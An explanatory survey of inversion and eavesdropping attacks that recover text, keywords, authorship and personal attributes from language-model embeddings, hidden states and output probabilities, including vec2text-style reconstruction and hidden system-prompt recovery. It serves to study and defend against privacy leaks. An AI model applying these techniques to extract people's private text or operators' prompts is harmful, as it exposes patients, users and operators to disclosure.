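# Inversion and eavesdropping attacks on language models and their representations

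## What a language model exposes, and to whom

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and much of modern search, turn every text into long lists of numbers before they do anything else with it. Companies store these lists in databases, send them between machines, return some of them to customers and publish others. An inversion attack recovers the original text from the numbers. An eavesdropper is an attacker who reads the numbers in transit or in storage, or watches the encrypted traffic around a model, without altering anything.

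Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, cautioned that these lists of numbers may retain many of the words in the original text, so sharing them is not necessarily safer than sharing the text, even though they look anonymous. How much they retain and who can obtain them both depend on the kind of list.

### One sentence through a model

*Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital that works with an outside organisation on a system for sending patients to the right department. The organisation asks for embeddings of the patients' symptom descriptions rather than the descriptions themselves. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a whole text, and an encoder is a model that produces it. The hospital may well agree because it expects the embeddings to reveal far less than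 the text. Suppose one patient wrote "sharp pain in left arm".

The encoder splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; we treat each of the five words here as one token. It then looks up each token in a learned table that assigns it a list of numbers, or vector. At this stage, anyone who has the table can recover a token by finding the row that matches its vector. The vectors then pass through the model's layers. Each layer mixes information between positions and outputs one new vector per token, called a hidden state. The hidden state for "pain" also depends on "sharp" and, in an encoder such as Google's BERT, which processes a sentence in both directions, on "left arm".

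If the hospital runs the whole model on its own machines, the hidden states stay there. If it sends the sentence to a cloud provider, the provider already has the text and gains nothing from inverting hidden states. An attacker has a reason to invert them under split inference, where one machine runs the first layers, another runs the rest, and the hidden states pass between them. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, considered an eavesdropper on such a link between a user's device and the cloud. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026), the attacker is the cloud server, which receives hidden states computed from medical queries or legal papers. In another arrangement, strangers each host a few layers of a model too large for any one of them to run. Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative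 Inference of Large Language Models*, call this collaborative inference. They consider a malicious participant who tries to recover the prompt, the text submitted to the model, from the hidden states, or "activations", that the previous participant passed on.

A server that generates text also keeps a key-value cache, which stores the attention keys and values for tokens it has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The model computes these directly from hidden states, so someone who can read the server's memory gets much the same information as they would from the hidden states.

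To get from five hidden states to one embedding, the encoder pools them. Pan and colleagues take the last hidden state, which belongs to a special token added to the sentence. Another common method, which Song and Raghunathan use, is the average over all ℓ tokens:

Φ(x) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_ℓ) / ℓ

Here Φ is the encoder, x the text and hᵢ the hidden state at position i. The pooled vector has the same length whether the patient wrote five words or five hundred: 768 or 1,024 numbers in the models that Pan and colleagues studied. Pooling therefore discards the arrangement of one vector per token. Designers also train sentence embeddings to place texts of similar meaning close together. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) gives this as one reason why attacks on embeddings do not carry over directly to hidden states.

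Embeddings leave their owner's systems more routinely than hidden states do. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement with a hosted vector database, a service that searches embeddings by similarity. The owner of the documents sends the host embeddings but no text. The host answers a search with the index of the matching document, which the owner then looks up in its own storage. The host still has every embedding, and so does any thief who copies the database.

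A generative model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then rescales the logits into next-token probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and so produces 32,000 probabilities. After "sharp pain in left", most of the probability may fall on "arm", with less on "leg" and "shoulder". The thousands of tiny probabilities for unsuitable tokens also depend on all the preceding text, which is why Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, try to recover the prompt from them.

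Ordinary users already know what they typed, but many services put a hidden system prompt before the user's words, and that prompt is worth recovering. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) separates this case from split inference, where the last participant sees the output from someone else's prompt. The user of a web service can collect many outputs from one system prompt, while the last participant gets only one. A service may return all the token probabilities, only the highest few, the probability of a requested token, or only text.

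The hospital might now use the sentence for training. Training compares the model's predictions with the actual text, expresses the error as a number called the loss, and computes the gradient, ∂loss/∂W, where W stands for the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. The gradient from each batch of text is used to set the direction and size of the parameter changes. In federated learning, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it, several clients train one model jointly by communicating with a server that combines their updates. The hospital keeps its records and sends gradients or parameter updates. The server's operator receives them, and an outsider may intercept them on the way. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes such interception in its survey, even for cases where client and server are both honest.

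After a model is trained on a sentence, its parameters carry some trace of it, mixed with traces of the rest of the training set. Anyone can download the parameters of an open model. Someone who can only send queries to a closed model may still try to make it reproduce training text, an attack called training data extraction.

A network observer, such as an internet provider, can usually see the size and timing of encrypted messages, both of which vary with what the model writes. It cannot see the messages' content or any of these numbers.

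| Exposed quantity | Typical holder | What an attacker may recover |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Partner in split inference; eavesdropper on the link | The submitted text, token by token; facts about its author |
| Key-value cache | Server operator; anyone who can read the server's memory | The submitted text |
| Embedding | Vector-database host; partner organisation; thief of a database | Attributes, keywords, some or all of a short text |
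| Next-token probabilities or output text | Ordinary user; last participant in split inference | A hidden system prompt; another user's prompt |
| Gradients | Server in federated learning; interceptor | Text in the current training batch |
| Parameters | Anyone who downloads the model; indirectly, any user | Passages of training text; whether a given text was in the training set |
| Size and timing of encrypted messages | Network observer | Topic or wording of a conversation |

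### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker has, does and wants. Two attacks on "embeddings" can differ so much in these respects that their success rates are barely comparable.

An attack depends first on what the attacker observes, including whether they have one embedding or a million and whether a defence has already distorted the numbers. It also depends on their access to the model. Song and Raghunathan define black-box access as the ability to compute Φ(x) for any text the attacker chooses, while white-box access also includes the architecture and all the parameters. The hospital's partner has white-box access because BERT is public. Someone who stole embeddings from a commercial encoder would normally have to pay to query it.

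Even queries are valuable, because they let an attacker check a guess. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues write the inversion of an embedding e as a search for the text whose own embedding lies closest to it:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(Φ(x), e)

Cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. If the similarity between the embedding of a guessed text and the target embedding is exactly 1, the attacker can take the guess as correct, since two texts very rarely share an embedding. The attacker can't try every text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of only five tokens.

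An attacker often learns to recover text from embeddings by using an auxiliary corpus, which is text the attacker already holds. The attacker runs this text through the encoder, then trains a second model on the resulting pairs to predict the text from its embedding. A corpus that resembles the target helps. For the hospital's data, Pan and colleagues suggest anonymised medical descriptions that another hospital has published for research. Unlabelled text costs almost nothing, but an attacker who wants to predict authors' sex or age needs examples labelled with that attribute.

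Sources define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Pan and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they have a corpus drawn from the same distribution as the target texts, and black-box if they know nothing about those texts. Both attackers need only query access to the encoder, so Song and Raghunathan would call both black-box. NIST includes the training data in white-box knowledge and places a range of grey-box cases between white-box and black-box. It defends the strong assumption as a way to test against the worst case. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* grants its attacker full knowledge of the defence for the same reason.

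Attackers can be passive or active, which is a separate question from what access they have. A passive attacker, usually called "honest-but-curious", follows the agreed procedure but keeps a copy of what it sees. *PANOPTICON* (2026), which describes a dataset for studying leaks of personal information, has a "passive but curious" participant with white-box access. An active attacker interferes with the procedure, as when a federated-learning server tampers with the model it sends out. Experimenting on a private copy of a public encoder does not make an attack active, because the experiments run on the attacker's own computer, where the hospital cannot detect them.

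In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) sort attackers by position, from the user who can only send prompts to the insider with privileged access to logs and data stores. They add that a realistic attacker may start in one position and work towards another.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker wants to learn. Pan and colleagues describe an attack as a map from an embedding z to some sensitive information s, where s is anything that a known rule could extract from the original text. In keyword inference, the rule is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text contains "arm". The attacker then chooses between two answers rather than among 10²² sentences, and doesn't need to reconstruct the grammar. Attribute inference also has a short list of answers, but the fact sought, such as the author's age or identity,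 need not appear in the text. For a submitted sentence, the most ambitious goal is to recover the full text. When the target is training text, the attacker may want the passage itself or may settle for membership inference, which means learning whether a particular text was in the training set. If the training set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

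### Training text and submitted text

Hidden states, embeddings and next-token probabilities can reveal text that someone submits to a finished model, while gradients and parameters can reveal the text used to train it. Coavoux and colleagues made this distinction and studied the risk to users' new text, whereas much of the earlier work on privacy in machine learning concerned the training set. NIST's terminology still reflects that earlier focus. For example, NIST defines attribute inference as extracting a sensitive attribute of a training record from partial knowledge of the rest of the record, while research on representations uses the term for predicting a private fact about any text or its author.

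Which defences are relevant depends on whether the text was used to train the model or given to it afterwards. Differential privacy during training guarantees that changing one protected input only slightly changes the probability of any result, but it does not protect a sentence that a patient later types into the trained model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore ask that any privacy evaluation specify whether the data are in the parameters, the current prompt, a document store or the logs. The same sentence can be in several of these places. For example, if a provider logs a patient's question and later trains on its logs, the question also becomes training data.

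### Where "model inversion" came from

The term "model inversion" is older than attacks on language models. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced it in a study of warfarin, a drug against blood clots whose correct dose depends partly on the patient's genes. A published linear regression predicts the dose from age, height, weight, other facts about the patient and variants of two genes. The attacker has the model, the patient's actual dose and some background facts, and tries to infer the patient's variants of those genes.

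One of the two genes has three possible combinations of variants. For each combination, the attacker fills in any other missing facts in every possible way and runs the completed records through the model. The attacker weights each record by how common its values are in the population and how well the predicted dose fits the real one, then adds up the weights for each combination and picks the combination with the largest total.

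This works because the list of candidates is short. A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, so Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, needed another method for face recognition systems. These systems return a confidence score with each name, and the researchers adjusted an image step by step to raise the score for the chosen person, which produced a likeness. NIST notes that this kind of model inversion reconstructs a representative of a class and cannot directly return the training data.

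Pan and colleagues distinguish their problem from the face attack, which aims at a typical image for a name and draws mainly on the model's parameters. Their attack tries to recover some or all of one particular text from its embedding. Gradual adjustment also does not work directly on words, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly darker and see whether the score improves, but cannot make "leg" slightly more like "arm". Morris, Zhao and colleagues do count prompt recovery as a form of model inversion, though they want the specific prompt and treat traces of training data as something to filter out. The survey by Yang and colleagues also uses the term for reconstructing training data from gradients. A paper's use of "model inversion" is therefore weak evidence of what its attacker holds or recovers.

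### Measuring what an attacker recovers

Exact match is the share of texts that an attack recovers perfectly, so three perfect sentences out of ten give 30%. The score depends on what counts as perfect. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) ignores capitalization and strips whitespace before comparing texts. If the true text is again "sharp pain in left arm", the paper counts "Sharp pain in left arm" as a success, though a stricter test would not.

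Token F1 measures the overlap of tokens regardless of order. It is the harmonic mean of the share of recovered tokens that are correct and the share of true tokens that the attack recovered. If the true text is "sharp pain in left arm", then "left arm in sharp pain" scores 100% and "sharp pain in right arm" scores 80%. BLEU measures the overlap of word sequences, so it penalises wrong order. "Left arm in sharp pain" gets a low BLEU score because it contains only two of the four original word pairs and none of the original three-word sequences. Token accuracy, one of the measures in *PANOPTICON*, counts a token as correct only if it is in the right position. "Pain in left arm" scores zero because omitting "sharp" moves every other word up one place.

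Some measures score the meaning of the recovered text or only its sensitive items. Cosine similarity compares the embedding of the recovered text with that of the original. "Stabbing pain in left arm" should score near 1, but "sharp pain in right arm" might too, even though it is a different complaint. The score also depends on the encoder used to produce the embeddings. Named-entity recovery counts only names, places and similar items. If a note contains a doctor's name and a town, an attack that recovers only the name scores 50%.

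The right measure for attribute inference is accuracy, compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If 70% of the patients are women, guessing "woman" every time is right 70% of the time, so an attack with 72% accuracy extracts almost nothing from the numbers. Defences also need a measure of utility, which is how well the protected numbers still serve their purpose. In the hospital's case, utility is the share of patients whom the system sends to the right department.

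## Inferring attributes and keywords from a representation

An attacker can infer one fact about a text without reconstructing the text. Suppose the hospital's partner wants to know which patients mentioned their chest. It can label an auxiliary corpus of medical sentences by whether each contains "chest" and compute their embeddings. It then trains a classifier to predict the label from the embedding, and applies it to the embeddings the hospital sent. This works if the encoder tends to put sentences with "chest" in a different region of the embedding space from sentences without it.

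### Age and gender from hidden states

Coavoux and colleagues tested this attack on the hidden states of small text classifiers. Each example in their experiments is a triple (x, y, z), where x is a text, y is the label the service needs, such as the topic of a blog post, and z is a list of private yes-or-no facts, such as whether the author is a woman.

The researchers first train the main classifier to predict y from x, and use its accuracy to measure utility. They then freeze it, feed it texts and record the pairs (r(x), z), where r(x) is the hidden state that an eavesdropper would see. Finally, they train a second network, the attacker, to predict z from r(x). For gender and age, their privacy score is 1 − X, where X is the attacker's average accuracy on the two. If an attacker could average 60% accuracy by always guessing the most common answers, the best possible privacy score would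 be 40%.

One set of texts consisted of Trustpilot reviews from five countries, with each reviewer's stated gender and one of two age groups, under 35 or over 45. The attacker learned almost nothing about gender, beating the most common answer by at most 1.2 percentage points in any country. It did so on age by 5 to 10.5 points in four countries, but by only 0.2 in the United States. The attacker learned more about gender from the hidden states for blog posts, identifying it 63.9% of the time, against 50.0% for guessing. It identified the blogger's age group 55.8% of the time, against 50.3% for guessing. A network trained to predict gender and age group directly from the blog text reached only 65.7% and 56.1%. The hidden state had therefore kept most of what such a network could find in the text, although the main classifier needed only information about the topic.

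A variant of the Trustpilot test added the reviewer's gender and age group to the start of the review as two extra tokens, because these facts can help a classifier judge sentiment. The attacker's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 81.3% on American reviewers' gender and from 63.4% to 75.3% on Danish reviewers' age. For French and German reviewers, however, its accuracy on gender still exactly matched that of always guessing the most common gender, even though the input now included the reviewer's gender.

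### Birth dates and DNA letters from embeddings

Coavoux and colleagues trained each of their networks for a single task. Pan and colleagues attacked embeddings from eight general-purpose models, which Google, OpenAI, Facebook and Baidu had published for use in any task. Their pipeline has the same four stages as the "chest" example: label a corpus, embed it, train a classifier g on the pairs, and apply g to the target embedding z. For a fact with K possible values, g outputs K probabilities and the attacker picks the value with the largest:

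ŝ = argmaxᵢ g(z)ᵢ

In their first type of attack, pattern reconstruction, the attacker knows the format of the hidden text and can generate unlimited training examples. Eight of the 18 digits in a Chinese citizen number give the holder's date of birth. There are nearly 40,000 possible dates, too many to handle conveniently with one classifier, so the researchers trained separate classifiers for year, month and day. They tested the classifiers on the embeddings of 1,000 randomly generated numbers.

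| Model | Year correct (%) | Month correct (%) | Day correct (%) | Whole date correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 72.5 | 80.2 | 83.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT | 73.5 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-2 | 62.6 | 66.4 | 62.4 | 25.9 |
| BERT | 66.1 | 61.6 | 53.9 | 21.9 |
| XLM | 57.2 | 50.9 | 64.2 | 18.7 |
| Ernie 2.0 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 46.5 | 15.2 |
| XLNet | 50.6 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 11.2 |
| RoBERTa | 45.4 | 44.1 | 30.7 | 6.1 |
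| Random guess | 1.0 | 8.3 | 3.3 | under 0.01 |

The whole-date figures are the products of the other three, so moderate error rates compound. RoBERTa looks the safest, with 6.1% of whole dates recovered, but the attack still found the right year 45% of the time, compared with 1% for a random guess. Pan and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa does better because it builds its tokens from bytes rather than characters. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 also builds its tokens from bytes and the attack recovered four times as many dates from it. All eight encoders received the citizen number alone. In a longer message, the embedding would also have to encode the rest of the text.

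The second test used DNA sequences of 20 letters, each A, C, G or T. A single letter at a known position can indicate a genetic disease. One classifier handled all 20 positions, so the researchers attached a numerical code to each embedding to specify which position to predict. The attack on GPT-2 found the right letter 62.4% of the time on average, compared with about 25% for random guessing, and 98.2% of the time at the best position. For most models, accuracy was highest near the ends of the sequence and lower in the middle.

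### Keywords, with and without similar text

Ordinary sentences have no fixed format, so in their second type of attack, Pan and colleagues tried to infer only whether a sentence contains a chosen word. They tested ten body-part words on short descriptions of medical treatment and ten city names on airline reviews. Half of the test sentences for each word contained it, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

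Pan and colleagues' "white-box" attacker, which has a sample of similar medical descriptions, was right 99.8% of the time on BERT embeddings, averaged over the ten words. Most sentences lack any given word, so the attacker balances its training data by substitution. It puts "ankle" in place of a random word in sentences without it, and replaces "ankle" with a random word in sentences that have it. Against three sizes of GPT-2, accuracy stayed above 90% with more than 100 similar sentences, but fell to between 59% and 69% with ten.

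Their "black-box" attacker has no medical text, so it builds its training set from restaurant reviews, again by substituting words. A plain classifier trained this way on XLNet embeddings for the word "head" was almost perfect on restaurant reviews but no better than chance on medical descriptions, because the boundary it had learned was almost perpendicular to the correct one for medical descriptions.

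To correct for this, the researchers used domain-adversarial training. A shared layer E first transforms each embedding. One classifier then predicts from E's output whether the keyword is present, and learns from the restaurant reviews, whose labels the attacker knows. Another predicts whether the embedding came from a restaurant review or from the hospital, and for this the attacker can use the intercepted embeddings themselves, since it knows where they came from. The layer E is trained to minimise

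L_keyword − λ L_domain

where the two terms are the losses of the two classifiers and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign pushes E to discard whatever distinguishes restaurant reviews from medical text, while keeping whatever reveals the keyword. With this method the attacker averaged 74.8% on BERT embeddings. The gain over a plain network was often small. For XLNet, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 60.1% on average over the training rounds and to 69.1% in the best round, but an attacker without labelled medical text would not know which round was best.

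The gap between 75% and 99.8% accuracy matters because real texts are not split evenly between those that contain a given word and those that don't. Suppose 1% of patients mention an ankle. A classifier that is right 75% of the time, whether or not the word is present, would flag about a quarter of all patients, and only about 3 in 100 of those flags would be correct. At 99.8% accuracy, about five in six flags would be correct.

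An attacker can also run many keyword classifiers on one embedding and rank the words by probability. Pan and colleagues did this with 50 medical words. For a text about removing a malignant growth of the trunk, arms or legs, the top three words were "arm", "trunk" and "malignant", which reveals the gist. For "application of ultraviolet light to skin", none of the top ten words appeared in the text. The researchers count this as a partial success because "radiation" ranked fourth, but "venous", "veins" and "centimeters" ranked above it.

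All of these attacks require knowing which encoder produced the embeddings. Pan and colleagues found this easy to work out. The number of dimensions narrows the choice, and a classifier then distinguished five models with 768-dimensional embeddings without error. A follow-up, *Evaluating Privacy Risks of Deep Learning Based General-Purpose Language Models*, identified the encoder among 13 models with nearly 100% accuracy, then inferred the length of the text with over 70% accuracy on average before probing for sensitive words. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) considers an attacker who can only query a search service and never sees an embedding. With specially designed queries, that attacker can still determine which of a set of known encoders the service uses.

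### Recognising an author from a few sentences

A program can label sentences for keyword inference by checking whether the keyword is present. Authorship is harder to label, so Song and Raghunathan gave their attacker only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. They then had it attribute each of a set of other sentences to one of 100 to 800 book authors, and counted an answer as correct if the true author was among its first five guesses.

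The attack worked best on encoders trained by contrastive learning. This method shows the encoder two neighbouring sentences, x_a and x_b, together with a set N of unrelated ones, and trains it to maximise

P(x_b | x_a) = exp(Φ(x_b)·Φ(x_a)) / Σ exp(Φ(x)·Φ(x_a))

where the sum runs over x_b and all the sentences in N. The probability is high when the embeddings of neighbours point the same way and those of unrelated sentences do not. Neighbouring sentences in a book have the same author, so the training also pulls together sentences by one author, although nobody gave the encoder any names. A simple linear classifier on these embeddings was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods of identifying authors by style and as classifiers using embeddings trained in other ways.

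A network trained on the sentences themselves was one of the weaker methods. Embeddings were more useful than the text to an attacker with few labels, even though they can't contain more information, because the encoder had already learned from 40 million sentences which differences in wording tend to go together. Better general-purpose training can therefore make the attack easier.

### Newer encoders and language models

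*Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses no labelled examples. The attacker embeds every candidate answer, such as "French" or "Brazilian", and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the target embedding.

On short Wikipedia biographies encoded with the open model BGE-Large-en, this method identified the right nationality 95.3% of the time, the right occupation 95.0% and the right date of birth 74.2%. Biographies tend to state such facts outright. The method did much worse on notes from an emergency department, where it was right 43.1% of the time for blood pressure and 53.8% for what happened to the patient next. The second figure may be little better than guessing if there were only two or three possible outcomes. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) translated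 embeddings from one encoder into the space of another, then applied a similar comparison, and usually beat a naive baseline on tweets and medical records.

The evidence for commercial encoders is more limited. Elaasar and Lopes reconstructed short texts from two of them in 2026, but they caution that their figures do not show how often an attacker could recover sensitive attributes.

Large language models also produce vectors that a company might store. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave hospital notes to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and tried to predict each patient's recorded race from the model's hidden states. With five equally common groups, guessing is right 20% of the time. Classifiers reached about 23% accuracy using the last token's hidden state and about 32% using the average over all tokens. The researchers suggest that the average combines faint cues from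 across the note. A classifier given doctors' own summaries of the same kind of hospital stay reached 29.8%.

Some recent models replace part of the key-value cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with every token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees only a tiny part of this state. On the small open model Qwen3.5-2B, 0.174% of the state was enough to estimate the ages of unfamiliar comment writers with an average error of 6.56 years, against 11.30 for the baseline. The writers and their comments were synthetic. In a separate test on a 350-million-parameter model from IBM's Granite family, 0.149% of the state revealed a private fact with four possible values 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another. It always revealed which of four rules the model had to follow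 in its answers. The test involved only 32 people, so the difference between the runs is not surprising. Fu and colleagues also found that private information remained recoverable after the conversation had moved on to public matters.

Across the older and newer results, attackers recovered facts stated in a text more reliably than facts it only hinted at. They recovered stated facts very accurately from BERT in 2020 and from BGE in 2024, at least when they knew what kind of text to expect. The margins over guessing were smaller for gender, age and race, at 14 points for the bloggers' gender and 12 for the patients' race. Even these margins can help someone with a million embeddings target a group, though they reveal little about any one person.

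Even without explicit disclosures, a text can reveal more about its author than these margins suggest. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) had a larger Llama model infer personal attributes from people's chat histories, after removing everything they had said explicitly about themselves. The model's F1 score, averaged over the possible answers, was 0.76 for gender, 0.51 for age group and 0.86 for country, while always giving the most common answer scored 0.52, 0.23 and 0.26. The model had the text itself, and whole histories rather than single texts, so the result does not show how much a vector retains.

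### Why one failed classifier proves little

A representation's owner needs to know the highest accuracy that any attacker's classifier could reach. An experiment tests only one or a few classifiers, so it gives a lower bound on that accuracy. A successful attack proves that information leaks, but a failed one may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong classifier. Coavoux and colleagues make this point about their own attacker, and note that the mutual information between r(x) and z would be a more direct measure but is hard to compute.

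Besides their classifiers, Pan and colleagues trained a standard decoder, a network that writes out a sentence word by word from an embedding. In training, where it received the correct previous words at each step, its loss fell almost to zero. When it had only the embedding, it kept repeating a random word, and searching its output for body parts was no better than guessing. A hospital that had tried only the decoder would have concluded that BERT embeddings of medical text were safe. The keyword classifiers, trained on the same kind of text, were right more than 99% of the time.

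A more powerful classifier can also miss information that a simpler one finds. On averaged hidden states from a fine-tuned version of Llama, Liu and colleagues got 32.2% with logistic regression, a simple linear method, and 27.0% with a more flexible two-layer network. An auditor who used only the network would have missed more than a third of the margin over chance. Results also depend on which vector is tested, so the near-chance result for the last token doesn't show that the result for the average over the same prompt would be too.

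A score exactly equal to the baseline, like the one for German reviewers' gender, suggests that the attacker gave the most common answer every time. The score doesn't show whether the main classifier discarded the gender token or the attacker failed to find it. This problem is worse when developers test a model with the same attacker they trained it to defeat. Coavoux and colleagues warn that such a test can overestimate privacy, so they freeze the finished model and train a new attacker from scratch.

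## Rebuilding a sentence from its embedding

With keyword classifiers, the hospital's partner can detect only the words it thought to test for. To learn anything else, it has to turn the embedding back into text. In 2020 researchers could recover about half of a sentence's words, in no particular order. By 2023 they could recover most short texts exactly, mainly because they had found a way to check a guess and improve it.

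### Words without their order

In the black-box attack by Song and Raghunathan, the attacker embeds 200,000 sentences from books and trains a network to predict from each embedding which words the sentence contains. One version of the network decides separately whether each word in the vocabulary is present. On BERT embeddings, 90% of the words it picked were correct, but it found only 37% of the words in the sentences. Another version picks one word at a time, taking its earlier picks into account. 60% of its picks were correct, and it found 59% of the words. Its F1 score ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across four encoders. When the attacker had no books and trained on 800,000 Wikipedia sentences instead, the scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.045.

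An attacker who has the encoder's parameters can search for the words directly. Words can't change gradually, so Song and Raghunathan let each position hold a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The attacker adjusts the weights step by step to bring the mixture's embedding closer to the target, then reads off the heaviest word at each position. This gave an F1 score of 0.57 on a shallow encoder but only 0.01 on BERT, which has 12 layers. For deep encoders the researchers therefore trained a linear map M that estimates, from the final embedding, the average of the sentence's original word vectors. The attacker then looks for a few words whose vectors add up to that average:

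min over z ≥ 0 of ‖Vᵀz − M(Φ(x))‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here V is the encoder's table of word vectors and z holds one weight for every word in the vocabulary. The last term penalises the total weight, so most weights end up at zero. The score on BERT rose to 0.50, still below the 0.60 achieved by the attacker who could only send queries. On three of the four encoders, learning from examples worked better than searching with full knowledge of the parameters.

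An attack that recovers half the words in a sentence can still miss the more useful half. In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, Li, Xu and Song (2023) ran both black-box methods against five newer encoders and recovered mostly common words such as "the" and "to", but fewer than 3% of the names, places and similar items. Even a perfect set of words would not distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice".

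### A decoder that writes sentences

Li and colleagues replaced the word-picking network with a decoder that has the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A GPT-2 model normally reads a list of word vectors and predicts the next word. The attacker puts the stolen embedding in front of that list, as if it were the vector of an extra first word, after resizing it if necessary. Training minimises

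−Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | Φ(x), w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

so the decoder learns to predict each word wᵢ from the embedding and the words before it. To attack, it writes a first word from the embedding alone, adds that word to its input and continues until it produces an end marker.

On short chat messages, the decoder's token F1 was between 53% and 63%, depending on the encoder, against 36% to 41% for the better of the two word-picking methods. The decoder recovered between 28% and 56% of the named items. Chat messages are predictable, so some of this could have been guessing. As a check, another GPT-2 model received the earlier conversation and the first word of the message, but no embedding. It produced 23% of the words in the original, while the attack produced 60% to 72%. Most of what the attack recovered must therefore have come from the embedding.

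The results were worse on questions and sentences drawn from Wikipedia, where token F1 was around 35% and the decoder recovered only 15% to 18% of the named items. For example, when the original question was about the population of Fresno, most of the reconstructions were about the population of "the city", and seven out of ten did not name it.

Pan and colleagues also trained a decoder in 2020, but it only repeated a random word. Both decoders received the correct previous words during training, so that practice can't explain the earlier failure. Li and colleagues started their decoder from random weights, so pre-training didn't help it. However, they attacked encoders that had been trained further to produce good sentence embeddings, while Pan and colleagues attacked general-purpose language models. The decoders also differed, and no experiment separates the effects of these two differences.

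The improvement did not carry over to every encoder. When Morris and colleagues tried the same kind of decoder on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder built for search, its BLEU score was 1.0 and its token F1 was 47%, slightly below the 51% of Song and Raghunathan's word-picking method. A decoder that writes a text once, from left to right, cannot detect its own errors, so Morris and colleagues added a way to detect them.

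### How vec2text corrects a guess

The vec2text method searches for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the stolen one. It needs only query access to the encoder and uses two networks, both based on Google's text-to-text model T5.

The attacker first trains an inverter, which generates an initial guess at the text. A small network turns the embedding e into 16 input vectors for T5, which learns to generate the original text from them. For GTR-base, the researchers trained the inverter on five million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. On new passages, it reached a token F1 of 67% but never recovered a whole passage.

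The attacker then runs the inverter over the training texts, embeds each guess and trains the second network, the corrector. Its input has four parts:

[e, ê, e − ê, words of the guess]

Here ê is the embedding of the guess. The corrector learns to produce the true text from this input, which includes the text of the guess and the difference e − ê. The difference shows in which direction the guess's embedding is wrong.

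A toy version with three-number embeddings shows one correction. Suppose "sharp pain in left arm" has the embedding e = (0.60, 0.64, 0.48), and the inverter's first guess is "sharp pain in right leg". The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets back ê = (0.60, 0.00, 0.80). All the vectors here have length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the sum of the products:

0.60 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.00 + 0.48 × 0.80 = 0.744

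The difference e − ê is (0.00, 0.64, −0.32). The corrector's training data included many guesses with similar differences where the correction was to change "leg" to "arm", so it writes "sharp pain in right arm". The encoder returns (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) for this text, and the similarity rises to 0.974. The next round uses the remaining difference, (0.00, 0.16, −0.16), and the corrector may change "right" to "left", bringing the similarity to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single number stands for "arm".

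The simplest, or greedy, version of the attack keeps one guess per round and can get stuck if the corrector produces no better text. Sequence-level beam search keeps several guesses. With a beam width of two, the attacker might keep both "sharp pain in right arm" and "sore left arm". The corrector generates two new versions of each, and the attacker embeds all four and keeps the two closest to e. Morris and colleagues used widths of up to eight. A width of eight gives 64 candidates a round, so a 50-round attack on one embedding requires up to about 3,200 queries to the encoder.

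Most of the attack's success comes from checking each guess by its embedding. After 50 greedy rounds, the corrector recovered 52.0% of 32-token passages exactly. A corrector trained without the guess's embedding recovered 4.2%. The first guess hardly mattered. After 20 rounds, the attack recovered 51.6% of passages when it started from the inverter's guess and 49.8% when it started from the word "the" repeated 32 times.

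The table below shows the main results. In each row, the test and training texts came from the same collection, which was Wikipedia for GTR-base and web passages for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

| Encoder and text length | First guess (% exact) | One correction (% exact) | 50 greedy rounds (% exact) | 50 rounds with beam search (% exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
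| ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0.0 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
| ada-002, 81 tokens on average | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The 40.6% for greedy rounds on GTR-base is hard to reconcile with the 52.0% that the same paper reports elsewhere for what looks like the same setting. These tests used unaltered embeddings, and adding a little random noise weakened the attack considerably.

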